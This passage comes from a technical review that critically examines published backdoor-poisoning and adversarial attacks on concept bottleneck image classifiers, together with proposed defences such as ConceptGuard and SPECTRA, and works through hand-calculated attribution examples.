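| CUB, 2% | 80.39% | 80.26% | 24.36% | 77.65% | 0.36% |
| CUB, 5% | 78.22% | 78.82% | 35.90% | 87.51% | 1.27% |
| CUB, 10% | 75.03% | 75.53% | 59.28% | 93.01% | 5.78% |
| AwA, 2% | 83.00% | 82.87% | 31.43% | 25.32% | 1.58% |
| AwA, 5% | 80.87% | 80.62% | 50.03% | 45.37% | 2.76% |
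| AwA, 10% | 76.13% | 76.99% | 64.80% | 65.32% | 8.96% |

Without poisoning, accuracy was 80.70% on CUB and 84.68% on AwA. At 10% poisoning, the bird model loses about five points, as might be expected when one training photograph in ten is labeled with the wrong species. An engineer with no clean model for comparison might not notice the drop. At 2%, the loss is under half a point, and CAT+ still succeeds on more than three quarters of the test photographs.

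The CUB rows all use class 0 as the target, and the choice of target strongly affects the results. When Lai and colleagues repeated the 10% experiment with 50 different target species, CAT's success rate ranged from 0.24% to 90.61% and CAT+'s from 0.03% to 95.11%, while clean accuracy stayed between about 74% and 76%. CAT averaged about 31% and CAT+ about 34%, and CAT+ did better than CAT for only 26 of the 50 species. Class 0 gave CAT+ its second-highest result, so the 93.01% is close to the best case, and the large lead of CAT+ over CAT in the table is mostly due to the choice of target species.

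This also weakens the paper's explanation of why CUB looks more vulnerable than AwA. Lai and colleagues attribute the gap (93.01% against 65.32%) to CUB's finer concepts, which give an attacker more to choose from. But the differences among target species within CUB are much larger than that gap, and when they changed the AwA target from class 0 to class 2, CAT+ rose to 79.13%. Comparing single classes therefore can't show whether finer concepts explain the gap.

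They also tested other models and datasets. With a vision transformer in place of the ResNet, CAT+ reached 72.05% on CUB, and clean accuracy fell by about six points. The text gives a CAT+ result of 93.82% on another collection of animal photographs, but the highest CAT+ value in the corresponding table is 79.67%. In the table, 93.82% is the value for CAT on photographs of fruit.

All of these results lack a control, because Lai and colleagues don't report how often overwriting the same 20 concept scores would make a clean model predict class 0. Doing so will sometimes change a clean model's label, since even small edits to the scores can do that. The random triggers partly make up for this, because they show that relabelling a tenth of the photographs as albatrosses isn't enough by itself. But they don't show how strongly the CAT+ trigger would push predictions towards albatrosses without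 any poisoning.

### The figure that aligns the attack with a photograph

Lai and colleagues call the figure "explainable vision alignment". It shows a photograph in the middle, with the edits made by CAT and CAT+ on either side. A value of 1 means that an attribute is in the picture, and 0 means that it is not. In the accompanying text, they write that all the concept changes are "aligned to the attributes" of the photograph.

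This is a drawn annotation in the sense of the first section. The values come from the attacker's edit, and the link to the photograph comes from a person recognising in the bird what the concept names refer to. The paper reports no gradient, mask or measurement behind it. One could draw the whole figure before training started, or for an attack that fails. CAT+ succeeded 95.11% of the time for species 52 and 0.03% for species 176, but figures drawn for the two species would look equally convincing.

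The word "aligned" is also hard to take literally. An edit that matched the photograph would either correct the label or leave it unchanged. The attacker gives the same 20 values to hundreds of randomly chosen birds, so many of those values must contradict the photographs. At most, "aligned" means that each edited concept names something a reader can look for in the picture. In that sense, the figure helps a reader see what is wrong with one poisoned label, but this is information about the training data only.

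In the main evaluation, the experimenters write the trigger into the scores after $g$ has finished. This changes neither the pixels nor any map computed from $g$, so even a better picture could not locate the trigger in the photograph.

Comparing a clean and a poisoned model can still show whether poisoning changed how $g$ processes photographs. An experimenter could compute maps for a trigger concept and also run a region test. If the trigger includes a wing colour, for example, the experimenter could cover the wing and check whether the score falls as far in the poisoned model as in the clean one.

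The result is hard to predict, but the maps might differ very little, because the edits are unrelated to what the photographs contain and so give $g$ no new image region to rely on. Lai and colleagues did not compare the maps.

### A demonstration that does change the photograph

Lai and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker outside the laboratory can usually submit only an image. They therefore trained a second network, called Image2Trigger_c, to redraw photographs so that $g$ detects the trigger but the picture stays close to the original.

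The two versions of the paper differ on which attack was tested with the redrawn photographs. In an appendix to the preprint, Lai and colleagues call the method an initial demo and apply it to CAT. The redrawn photographs produced the trigger in 72.17% of cases, and the attack succeeded in 53.29%, down from 59.28% with overwritten scores. In the journal version, the same 53.29% is attributed to CAT+, with 93.01% as the upper limit. Two different attacks are unlikely to have the same success rate to two decimal places, so one of the attributions is probably wrong.

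If the trigger appears in 72.17% of the photographs and works as often as it does with overwritten scores, the attack should succeed in about 43% of cases for CAT and 67% for CAT+. The reported value lies between the two, so this calculation doesn't settle which attack was used. Partial triggers may sometimes be enough, or the redrawing may push photographs towards the target class in some other way.

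The versions also differ on how visible the changes are. The preprint lists image similarity among the things that need improvement. The journal version calls the changes largely imperceptible and gives a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 32.4 decibels. For pixel values between 0 and 1, this ratio is related to the typical (root mean square) pixel change $r$ by

$$\text{PSNR}=-20\log_{10} r,\qquad r=10^{-32.4/20}\approx 0.024$$

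or about 6 steps on the usual scale of 255. Many people would miss a change of that size, at least in a busy photograph. Yet the caption under the paper's pairs of original and redrawn photographs still mentions limitations in image similarity, and the paper reports no test with viewers.

Here an experimenter could answer the question about regions, because the pixels differ. They could restore the original pixels on the wing and see whether the wing concepts in the trigger disappear. The paper prints only the pairs of photographs, without a difference image or a region test. It also lacks a run of the same method against a clean model. It is therefore unclear how much of the 53.29% the poisoning contributed, since redrawing a photograph so that $g$ detects absent concepts is much the same as concept introduction, which works without any backdoor. Unlike the attack on the training labels,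 this attack also requires the trained model, or a good copy of it, to train the redrawing network.

A user who reads the concept list has some protection in this scenario, because they would see the label "albatross" together with the trigger, which is up to 20 attributes that a wren doesn't have.

### Masks from Neural Cleanse

The only masks in the paper that come from a poisoned model are a by-product of Neural Cleanse, a method for detecting ordinary backdoors. In an ordinary backdoor, the attacker adds a visible pattern, such as a small patch, to some training photographs. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest mask and pattern that would make the model assign other photographs to that class. A class with a backdoor should need an unusually small mask. The method measures this with an anomaly index, which is the distance of a mask's size from the median divided by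 the typical spread, and treats values above 2 as suspicious.

Lai and colleagues applied it to a bird model that they had poisoned with CAT at 10%, with class 0 as the target. It flagged classes 16 and 44, with indices of 2.24 and 2.60. Class 0 had an index of 1.04, and its mask was slightly larger than the median, the opposite of what a backdoor should cause. (Class 2 had an index of 2.51, but its mask was also larger than usual, which is presumably why they don't count it as flagged.)

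The mask sizes suggest that the search found nothing specific to any class. The listed values run from about 24,600 to 25,500, all within 2% of the median. The model takes images of 256 by 256 pixels, so if a mask has one value between 0 and 1 per pixel, the typical mask adds up to about 38% of the image, far more than a small patch. With 200 classes and a roughly normal spread, four or five classes should also fall more than two units below the median by chance. The printed masks for classes 0, 16 and 44 therefore don't locate the backdoor. They would also concern the class score, not a concept score.

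Lai and colleagues attribute the failure to poisoned concept lists looking like rare but valid birds, and so not standing out as unusual data, but they report no measurement of this. A simpler explanation is that Neural Cleanse looks for one pattern of pixels that works on every photograph, and here that pattern would have to push 20 concept scores to the right values at once. The test covered only one CAT model and one detection method, so it gives little support to the paper's broader claim that standard defences fail.

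### Three experts and GPT-4V

Lai and colleagues also tested whether people would notice the edited labels. They gave three computer vision experts a mix of 30 poisoned and 30 clean concept lists from CUB. The experts also received the photographs and class labels, but were told to look for signs of poisoning in the concepts and to avoid relying on the rest. GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that accepts images, judged the same 60 examples three times.

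The paper reports accuracy, precision (the share of accusations that were right), recall (the share of poisoned lists found) and F1, which combines precision and recall. From these one can recover the counts:

| Judge | Poisoned lists called poisoned (of 30) | Clean lists called poisoned (of 30) | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 30 | 29 | 0.517 | 0.674 |
| Expert 2 | 8 | 9 | 0.483 | 0.340 |
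| Expert 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.483 | 0.061 |
| GPT-4V, first | 26 | 30 | 0.433 | 0.605 |
| GPT-4V, second | 28 | 30 | 0.467 | 0.636 |
| GPT-4V, third | 29 | 30 | 0.483 | 0.652 |

No judge did meaningfully better than chance. This is hard to see from the F1 scores, because a judge who called all 60 lists poisoned would score 0.667. The expert with the highest F1, 0.674, did almost that, and GPT-4V called every clean list poisoned. The experts' scores differ mainly because some called many more lists poisoned than others did.

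The results suggest that poisoned lists are hard to tell from clean ones when read one at a time. But the results come from only three experts, who worked under a rule that a real inspector would have no reason to follow.

### Comparing the labels with the photographs

Two details of the study suggest that checking the labels against the photograph is harder than it sounds. In the interview afterwards, the first expert reported focusing on how the concepts related to the images, despite the instructions, and complained that much of the data was "actually mislabeled". If the interviews follow the same numbering as the results, this expert called 59 of the 60 lists poisoned. GPT-4V also received the photographs and rejected nearly everything.

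Mislabelling is common here because Lai and colleagues keep each photograph's own labels, including the crowdworkers' mistakes, and leave out the majority vote that Koh and colleagues used to clean up CUB. A wrong wing colour is therefore weak evidence of an attack. But crowdworkers' mistakes vary from one photograph to the next, while the attacker writes the same 20 values every time, so mismatches counted for each concept over many photographs should be concentrated in the trigger concepts. None of these papers includes this test.

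The poisoning is much easier to spot in the species labels. CAT as tested also changes the class, so the poisoned data contain wrens, gulls and hummingbirds labelled as the target species. Anyone comparing photographs with species names would find the first errors within minutes. The experts were told to disregard the class labels as well.

Even this may be unnecessary in the CUB experiments. The attack may be hard to see in a single concept list, but it makes one class conspicuously large. CUB has about 59 photographs of each species, which leaves about 30 per species if half are used for training. At 10% poisoning, the attacker adds roughly 590 photographs to class 0, so an engineer who counted the labels would find one species with about 20 times as many photographs as the others. At 2% poisoning, the attacker would still add about 120.

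The majority vote would not help if the engineers applied it after the poisoning. In class 0, the 590 edited lists would outnumber the 30 genuine ones, so the vote would assign the trigger to every real albatross.

An attacker could avoid most of these traces by editing only the concept labels of photographs that already belong to the target class. Lai and colleagues define this variant as a clean-label attack but concentrate on the other one. The species names would be right and the counts normal, so an inspector would have to compare the concept labels with the photographs to find the edits. But the attacker would have only about 30 photographs to edit, roughly 0.5% of the training data.

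### ConceptGuard

In *Guarding the Gate*, largely the same researchers (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proposed ConceptGuard, a defence that doesn't inspect the labels. It groups the concepts by the similarity of their names, trains a separate classifier on each group, and lets the classifiers vote on the species. If the trigger were a single concept, such as olive eyes, only its group's classifier would learn the false association, and the others could outvote it.

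With 5% poisoning and four groups, ConceptGuard reduced CAT's success rate on CUB from 44.66% to 11.55% and CAT+'s from 89.68% to 17.16%. On AwA, with six groups, CAT's rate fell from 48.24% to 13.68% and CAT+'s from 63.81% to 9.24%. On unpoisoned CUB data, ConceptGuard's vote was 83.03% accurate, compared with 81.65% for a single model.

The results depend heavily on the number of groups, and not in a regular way:

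| Dataset and attack | No defence | 3 groups | 4 groups | 5 groups | 6 groups | 10 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, CAT | 44.66% | 30.78% | 11.55% | 25.95% | 23.84% | 10.22% |
| CUB, CAT+ | 89.68% | 42.75% | 17.16% | 16.64% | 20.12% | 19.33% |
| AwA, CAT | 48.24% | 28.84% | 48.77% | 10.54% | 13.68% | 3.73% |
| AwA, CAT+ | 63.81% | 57.56% | 5.36% | 67.54% | 9.24% | 5.15% |

On AwA, using four groups had no effect on CAT, and CAT+ was slightly more successful with five groups than with no defence. An engineer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure these success rates, so can't use them to choose the number of groups. Ten groups worked well in all four rows and would probably be the safer choice on this evidence, though they take more computation.

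Lai and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Let $N_y$ be the number of classifiers that vote for the winning species $y$ when the training data are clean, and $N_l$ the number for another species $l$. The prediction is safe from any trigger with at most

$$\frac{N_y-\max_{l\neq y}\big(N_l+\mathbb 1[y>l]\big)}{2}$$

concepts, where the indicator accounts for the way the method breaks ties. The reasoning is that each trigger concept belongs to one group and can corrupt at most one classifier. A corrupted classifier can take a vote from $y$ and give it to a rival, which reduces the lead by two. With four groups, even a unanimous vote gives a value of at most 2. The trigger in the bird experiments has 20 concepts, so the guarantee doesn't cover the attack that the paper tests, and it would take at least 40 groups to do so.

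The proof also assumes that poisoning doesn't affect a classifier whose group contains no trigger concept. In CAT, the attacker also changes the species labels, and these wrong labels go into the training data of every group. A classifier for beak shapes would still learn from photographs of wrens labeled "albatross", even if the trigger had nothing to do with beaks. The classifier would have no trigger to respond to, but the wrong labels can still change its vote. The guarantee therefore doesn't strictly hold for attacks that relabel the species, even if the trigger has only one or two concepts.

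## Attacks computed on the concept scores alone

In the main tests of CAT, the experimenters overwrote the concept scores with a pattern that the attacker had fixed before training. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, starts from a finished CBM instead and computes the smallest change to the scores that makes $f$ choose another class. The paper also claims that a larger change in the scores always requires a larger change in the image. If that were true, a defence of the concept scores would protect against altered photographs as well. (Sridhar is one of the writers who swap the letters $f$ and $g$.)

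### The smallest change that flips the label

Suppose that $f$ is linear, so that class $k$ has the score $s_k(c)=w_k\cdot c+b_k$. The model predicts class $y$, and the attacker wants class $t$. The margin to overcome is $m=s_y(c)-s_t(c)$. Adding $\delta$ to the concept scores reduces the margin by $(w_t-w_y)\cdot\delta$, so the two classes tie when

$$(w_t-w_y)\cdot\delta=m$$

For a given length of $\delta$, the left side is largest when $\delta$ points in the same direction as $w_t-w_y$. The shortest solution is therefore

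$$\delta=\frac{m}{\|w_t-w_y\|^2}\,(w_t-w_y),\qquad \|\delta\|=\frac{m}{\|w_t-w_y\|}$$

For example, a model might have two concepts, "brown crown" and "hooked bill", and two classes, wren and albatross. The wren has weights $(2,0)$, the albatross has weights $(0,1)$, and there are no constants $b_k$. A photograph with concept scores $(1,1)$ gives the wren a score of 2 and the albatross a score of 1, so $m=1$. The albatross weights minus the wren weights are $(-2,1)$, with squared length 5, so the formula gives $\delta=(-0.4,\,0.2)$. The new concept scores are $(0.6,\,1.2)$, which give both classes a score of 1.2.

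A tie does not flip the label, so Sridhar adds a small constant to $m$. The score of 1.2 is a more serious problem, because a sigmoid never exceeds 1. If "hooked bill" can't rise, the attacker has to lower "brown crown" to 0.5, a change of length 0.5 instead of 0.45. The optimisation does not constrain the scores to the valid range. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) prevents this in a similar calculation with a rule that one may not add a concept the image already contains.

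Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) had already derived the formula for linear classifiers in *DeepFool*, with the image in place of the concept scores, and multiplied the result by 1.02 to get past the tie between classes. Sinha and colleagues attacked CBM concepts in 2022, and Sinha and Zhang's 2025 survey already had a heading for perturbations in concept space, with CAT under it, so the paper's claim to be the "first systematic study" of attacks on concepts in CBMs is wrong. In *Concept-based Adversarial Attacks*, Schneider and Apruzzese (2022) altered the upper layers of ordinary networks, where units encode meaningful concepts, and reconstructed images from the result.

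### Which concepts the change names

Each entry of $\delta$ is proportional to the difference between the two classes' weights for the corresponding concept. The photograph affects only the margin $m$, and so the length of $\delta$. For any two photographs of wrens with the albatross as the target, $\delta$ changes the same concepts in the same proportions, even if a branch hides the crown in one photograph.

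The calculation uses the weights, the constants and the scores, but not the pixels or $g$. If one network scores "brown crown" from the crown and another scores it from the branch, but both output the same scores, they get the same $\delta$. So $\delta$ doesn't identify any part of the photograph.

$\delta$ describes how $f$ separates two classes, and other researchers use similar calculations as explanations. *Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) gives the general definition of a counterfactual explanation, which is the closest data point that the classifier labels differently. *CLIP-QDA* (2023) changes one concept at a time to answer questions like whether a cat's label would change if its ears were less pointy. In the wren example, lowering "brown crown" by 0.5 is enough by itself to change the label, while "hooked bill" would have to rise by 1 to a score of 2, which is impossible.

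Sridhar motivates the attack with a hawk that becomes a crane when "curved beak" changes to "straight beak". The shortest change is usually harder to read than this, because it spreads over many concepts. The undefended model in the paper has 312 concepts and an average minimal change of 0.46. If all the weight differences were equally large, each score would move by only $0.46/\sqrt{312}\approx0.026$. Hardly any concept would cross 0.5, and a user would see nearly the same list beside a new label, much as in the attack by Opsahl and Antun.

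### The claimed link to pixels

The argument about pixels begins with a correct bound. Assume that $g$ is $L$-Lipschitz, which means that the scores never change by more than $L$ times the change in the image. An image change $\delta_x$ that produces the concept change $\delta_c$ then satisfies

$$\|\delta_x\|\ge\frac{\|\delta_c\|}{L}$$

This is a minimum size for the change and does not determine where in the image it occurs. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of length 1 could move one value from 0 to 1, or move all 150,528 values by about 0.0026 each.

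The minimum may also be very low. A common way to bound $L$ is to multiply together the largest stretching factor of each layer. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, describes this bound as quick to compute but typically loose. Sridhar gives no value of $L$ for the bird model. If it were 1,000, a concept change of 0.46 would guarantee only that the image changed by at least 0.00046.

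The paper's Theorem 1 goes further. It takes two concept changes, the second longer than the first, and states that the smallest image changes that produce them satisfy

$$\|\delta_x^{(2)}\|-\|\delta_x^{(1)}\|\;\ge\;\frac1L\Big(\|\delta_c^{(2)}\|-\|\delta_c^{(1)}\|\Big)$$

provided that $g$ is locally invertible. This is false. Let the image have two pixels and let $g(x)=(x_1,\,10x_2)$, which is invertible and has $L=10$. The concept change $(1,0)$ requires an image change of 1. The concept change $(0,2)$ is twice as long but requires an image change of only 0.2, because the second pixel has ten times as much effect. According to the theorem, $0.2-1$ would have to be at least $0.1$. Dividing both changes by ten, so that they fit between 0 and 1, does not help.

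The mistake is to subtract one lower bound from another. To show that the longer concept change needs the larger image change, one also needs an upper limit on the image change for the shorter one. A two-sided condition would provide it:

$$\mu\|x-x'\|\le\|g(x)-g(x')\|\le\nu\|x-x'\|$$

*Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Lojasiewicz Networks* (2024) calls the ratio $\nu/\mu$ the distortion. For an invertible $g$ with this property, the order is certain only if the longer concept change is more than $\nu/\mu$ times as long as the shorter one, which is 10 times in the example. A network that turns a whole photograph into 312 scores cannot have the property everywhere, since *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) proves that no network that reduces the number of dimensions is bi-Lipschitz. For small changes around one photograph, it would be enough for the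 network to be about equally sensitive in all directions of concept space. The paper doesn't measure this either.

An attacker who works on the image also has no reason to aim for the shortest concept change. In the two-pixel network, with the wren and albatross weights and starting scores $(0.5,\,0)$, the margin is again 1 and the shortest concept change is again $(-0.4,\,0.2)$, mostly in "brown crown". Producing it takes an image change of length 0.40. But the shortest image change that ties the classes is about $(-0.019,\,0.096)$, with length 0.098, and it moves the concepts by $(-0.019,\,0.96)$, nearly all in "hooked bill". Explanations of the attack on the scores and the attack on the image would therefore name different concepts, and only the attack on the image depends on $g$.

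### SPECTRA and the norm of 4,200

Sridhar's defence, SPECTRA, adds a reward for long minimal changes to the usual training loss:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_C+L_Y-\lambda_s\log\!\big(1+\|\delta_{\min}\|^2\big)$$

The tests use 15 of the 200 CUB species. A small ResNet (ResNet-18) feeds 312 sigmoid concept scores, and $f$ is a single linear layer. The abstract reports that the minimal change grows from 0.46 to over 4,200 while accuracy stays within 2.2% of the baseline. The results for different weights $\lambda_s$ do not support this combination:

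| $\lambda_s$ | Accuracy | Minimal change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.004 | 77.3% | 0.58 |
| 0.075 | 73.3% | 0.84 |
| 0.079 | 70.7% | 1.97 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.30 |
| 0.092 | 60.2% | 236.07 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,249.58 |
| 0.300 | 54.9% | 49,129,937 |
| 1.000 | 46.0% | 36,764,692 |

The paper recommends $\lambda_s=0.083$, where the loss of accuracy is small and the minimal change is 14.30. At the setting where the minimal change is 4,249.58, the model loses 10.6 points of accuracy. Even the small loss is uncertain, since accuracy rose by five points between the first two rows. If the test set had about 30 photographs per species, chance alone would give each accuracy figure a standard error of about two points.

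The larger values cannot be the lengths of minimal changes. Every concept score lies between 0 and 1, so two valid lists of 312 scores are at most $\sqrt{312}\approx17.7$ apart. A model that is right on 61.6% of photographs from 15 species must predict more than one class. Every valid list therefore has another valid list with a different label within 17.7 of it, and the shortest change that flips the label can't be longer than that. The table calls the column a relative norm, but rescaling doesn't explain the discrepancy, because the values are the reciprocals of the paper's "attackability" score, which the paper defines as one divided by the unscaled length of $\delta$.

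The likely source is the second of two formulas in the paper. A targeted attack must put $t$ ahead of every other class, not only ahead of $y$. Sridhar writes these conditions as $A\delta\ge b$, with one row $w_t-w_k$ of $A$ for each rival class $k$ and the margins (plus the small constant) in $b$. The algorithm then returns by default

$$\delta=A^{\dagger}b$$

where $A^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse, a tool for solving systems of equations. It turns each "at least" into "exactly". Instead of looking for scores at which the target wins, it looks for scores at which all 15 classes are practically tied.

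Suppose we add a gull to the wren and the albatross, with weights $(0,0)$ and a constant of $-5$. At the original concept scores $(1,1)$, the gull's class score is far below the other two, so it doesn't affect the attack, and $(-0.4,\,0.2)$ is still the shortest change. The pseudoinverse instead gives $(-3.5,\,-6)$, which lowers the class scores of the wren and the albatross to the gull's $-5$. If the gull's weights are $(0,\,0.99)$, almost the same as the albatross's, the pseudoinverse gives $(-251,\,-501)$. That change has a length of about 560, although valid lists are at most 1.4 apart and the nearest class boundary has not moved.

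Training could exploit this by making $f$'s weights for some classes nearly alike while their constants differ. The pseudoinverse solution then becomes enormous, which earns the reward without any gain in robustness. This would fit the falling accuracy, but it is an inference because the paper doesn't state which formula produced the table. The single-boundary formula could give such values only if the experiment used a fixed target class instead of the nearest one, contrary to the paper's definition. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues find the nearest boundary with the single-boundary formula alone, by applying it to each rival class and taking the shortest result.

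The distance of 14.30 at the recommended setting is possible but doubtful. It corresponds to completely switching about 204 of the 312 concepts. If a typical bird has a tenth of the attributes, two birds differ in at most about 62 of them, a distance of 7.9. Replacing one bird's attributes with another's would then flip the label with a much smaller change. The concept scores may have drifted far from the concept labels under SPECTRA, but the paper reports no concept errors, although it names them as a measure.

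Sridhar also offers a guarantee that robustness grows exponentially with $\lambda_s$. The inequality behind it contains the average stability loss, which is itself computed from $\|\delta_{\min}\|$, the quantity the inequality is meant to bound. The inequality would hold with any $\lambda_s$ between 0 and 2 even for a model trained without SPECTRA, so it does not predict the effect of training. The formula for $\delta$ takes the same time to evaluate whatever the length of the result, so the paper is wrong that a long $\delta$ makes an attack "computationally infeasible".

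### Pictures of concept changes

The paper's heat maps show a different attack. In one example, PGD with a bound of 0.1 changes the tail of a black-footed albatross, and the undefended model then predicts a least auklet. In the other, noise with a bound of 0.4 on the breast changes the prediction from sooty albatross to Laysan albatross. SPECTRA keeps the correct label both times. The heat maps are difference images, and the caption describes the changes as localised to the target part. Ordinary PGD changes pixels across the whole photograph, so the experimenter probably confined the changes to the tail and the breast. In that case, the maps show where the experimenter allowed changes. The figure compares class probabilities and gives no concept scores, so it doesn't show whether the tail pixels changed the tail concepts.

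Zhang and colleagues turned concept changes into images using a bird-image generator with an internal layer of 15 named concepts, each with one value for "present" and one for "absent". They swapped these values for a few randomly chosen concepts, regenerated the image, and gave it to the classifiers. Class changes correlated more closely with the size of the change in the CBM's own concept scores than with the number of concepts that had flipped. This fits the formula for linear models, in which a concept with equal weights in both classes has no effect on the choice between them.

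They also express guarantees as a whole number of flipped concepts, at most 15, which avoids impossible distances. To compute this number, they flip each concept at random with a fixed probability, such as 10%, let the classifier vote over many of the resulting images, and calculate how many concepts an attacker could flip without changing the winning class. The guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, and only for the voting classifier on the generator's images.

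Subtracting the image before a flip from the image after it would give a difference image for a named concept, such as "brown crown". This would show where the generator draws the brown crown, not which part of the image the CBM uses to score the concept. If the generator has learned that brown crowns go with brown backs, it may repaint both, and either change could affect the CBM's score.

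## Tracing one erased concept to image regions, step by step

A difference image shows where an attacker changed a photograph, but not which changes removed the concept. For a network small enough to calculate by hand, we can identify those changes exactly and compare the result with each kind of picture. The same calculation extends to real networks, with some complications.

### A network with three regions

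Suppose a photograph of a bird has only three regions, a wing, a beak and a background, and each region has a single brightness value between 0 and 1. The values are $W=0.8$ for the wing, $B=0.5$ for the beak and $K=0.5$ for the background. The network computes the logit for "striped wing" as

$$\ell = 2W + 6K - 4.2$$

This gives $1.6+3.0-4.2=0.4$, or a score of 0.60, so the concept counts as present. The background has three times the weight of the wing, perhaps because birds with striped wings often appeared against a bright sky in the training photographs. The network therefore fails at locality, as Margeloiu and colleagues suspect real CBMs do.

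An attacker may now change each value by at most 0.1, using the sign of the gradient to choose the direction. The wing and background both have positive weights, so the attacker lowers the wing to 0.7 and the background to 0.4. The beak has a weight of zero, so its value stays the same. The new logit is $1.4+2.4-4.2=-0.4$, the score drops to 0.40, and "striped wing" disappears from the list. We can assume the predicted species stays the same.

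### The same attack in different pictures

| Method | Wing | Beak | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference image | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Gradient of the logit, clean and attacked | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Gradient times input, clean | 1.6 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Gradient times input, attacked | 1.4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Basic LRP, clean | 0.14 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Basic LRP, attacked | −0.15 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Contribution to the change in the logit | −0.2 | 0 | −0.6 |
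| Logit after restoring only this region | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

Each contribution in the second-to-last row is the weight times the change in brightness. The contributions add up to −0.8, the total change in the logit. The wing accounts for 25% of this change and the background for 75%, although the difference image shows the two regions as equal.

The gradient map shows that the background matters more, but it is the same before and after the attack. The gradient of the score is also unchanged, because the sigmoid happens to be equally steep at 0.4 and −0.4. SmoothGrad would average identical maps and return the same one. A reader who compared the two maps might conclude that nothing had changed. That is true of the network's rule, but the attacker did change the photograph.

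With gradient times input, the background keeps a large positive value even after the attack erases the concept. The maps from before and after the attack look similar, but subtracting one from the other gives the right contributions. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives the same numbers here because the logit is linear.

Subtracting the LRP maps works less well. Under the basic rule, both regions switch from evidence for the concept to evidence against it, and in the difference between the maps the wing gets 36% of the change and the background 64%. The error comes from the constant −4.2, which the rule spreads over the regions in proportion to their contributions. A version of LRP that treats the constant as a separate input would return the same values as gradient times input.

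The last row is a region test. Restoring the background alone brings the concept back, but restoring the wing alone does not. If the experimenter recorded only whether the concept was present, the wing would look irrelevant. But this result depends on how far the clean logit was from the threshold. With a constant of −4.5, the clean logit would have been 0.1, and the change to the wing would have erased the concept on its own. It is therefore better to record the logit.

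Hiding a region is another, different test. Blacking out the wing in the clean photograph would lower the logit to −1.2, and the concept would disappear. This doesn't contradict the restoration test. The concept depends on the wing having some brightness, but the attacker's small change there was not enough to remove the concept.

### From the clean image to the attacked one

In a real network the gradient changes from one image to the next, so one can't multiply each change by a fixed weight. The solution is to follow the logit along the straight line from the clean image $x$ to the attacked image $x+\delta$. By the chain rule, the logit changes along this line at the rate

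$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\ell(x+\alpha\delta)=\sum_i \delta_i\,\frac{\partial \ell(x+\alpha\delta)}{\partial x_i}$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. Integrating both sides gives the total change on the left and one term per pixel on the right:

$$\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)=\sum_i A_i,\qquad A_i=\delta_i\int_0^1\frac{\partial \ell(x+\alpha\delta)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

This is Integrated Gradients with the clean image as the baseline. The gradient is constant in the three-region network, so the formula gives −0.2 for the wing and −0.6 for the background. Reversing the line changes only the signs.

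Sundararajan and colleagues advise against using an adversarial image as a baseline, because the attributions may include artefacts of the attack. They wanted to explain an ordinary prediction, but the aim here is to explain the attack itself, so the map should include the attack's effects. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) uses adversarial examples as baselines, on the grounds that if the baseline always changes the output, attribution becomes a search for the features that change the decision.

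Each $A_i$ contains the factor $\delta_i$, so an unchanged pixel has no share. This is an advantage for tracing an attack, because a pixel that the attacker didn't change can't have caused the change. With a black baseline, the corresponding factor is a drawback because black pixels get no share, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also notes.

Subtracting two ordinary maps can assign part of the change to a region the attacker did not alter. Suppose a logit is the product $WK$, where $W$ is the wing's value and $K$ is the background's. The attacker lowers $K$ from 0.5 to 0.4 and leaves $W$ at 0.8, so the product falls from 0.40 to 0.32. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients splits a product equally between its two factors, so the attribution of each region falls from 0.20 to 0.16. Subtracting the maps therefore assigns half of the change to the unchanged wing. Integrating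 along the line from the clean image to the attacked one correctly assigns all of it to the background.

A sum again approximates the integral, so one should check that the shares add up to the measured change. This check is needed even on a short line, because Smilkov and colleagues found swings in the gradient.

It also helps to keep the shares in logit units rather than convert them to percentages, because some changes can raise the logit while others lower it. If the wing raised it by 0.4 and the background lowered it by 1.2, the shares would be −50% and 150% of the net change, which is hard to interpret.

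### Many pixels with small weights

In a real image, a wing covers thousands of pixels, and the background usually covers many more. Under the bound that Sinha and colleagues use, a larger region therefore lets the attacker make a larger total change.

For a linear logit with a weight $w_i$ for each pixel, an attacker who wants to lower the logit moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ against the sign of its weight. The contribution of a region $R$ is then

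$$-\epsilon\sum_{i\in R}|w_i| = -\epsilon\, n_R\,\bar w_R$$

where $n_R$ is the number of pixels in the region and $\bar w_R$ their average weight, ignoring signs. Suppose the wing has 4,000 pixels with an average weight of 0.003, and the background has 36,000 pixels with an average weight of 0.001. With $\epsilon=1/60$, slightly more than 4/255, the wing contributes $-0.2$ and the background $-0.6$. These are the same 25% and 75% as before, although each wing pixel now has three times as much influence as a background pixel.

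The background contributes more than the wing in total, but only because it is nine times as large. A background patch the size of the wing would contribute about −0.07. A heat map of these shares would show a bright wing on a background one third as bright, and most viewers would probably mistake the wing for the main cause. Researchers who use such maps should report the total for each region as well as the average per pixel.

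The attacker also has to choose the sign of each change. If every pixel instead moved up or down by 1/60 at random, most of the effects would cancel. Assuming that all weights within a region have the same size, the typical effect would be

$$\epsilon\,\bar w_R\sqrt{n_R}\approx 0.003$$

for the wing and, by coincidence, also for the background. Together they would typically shift the logit by about 0.004, compared with 0.8 for the attack. A large background share under attack therefore doesn't mean that ordinary variations in the background would often change the concept.

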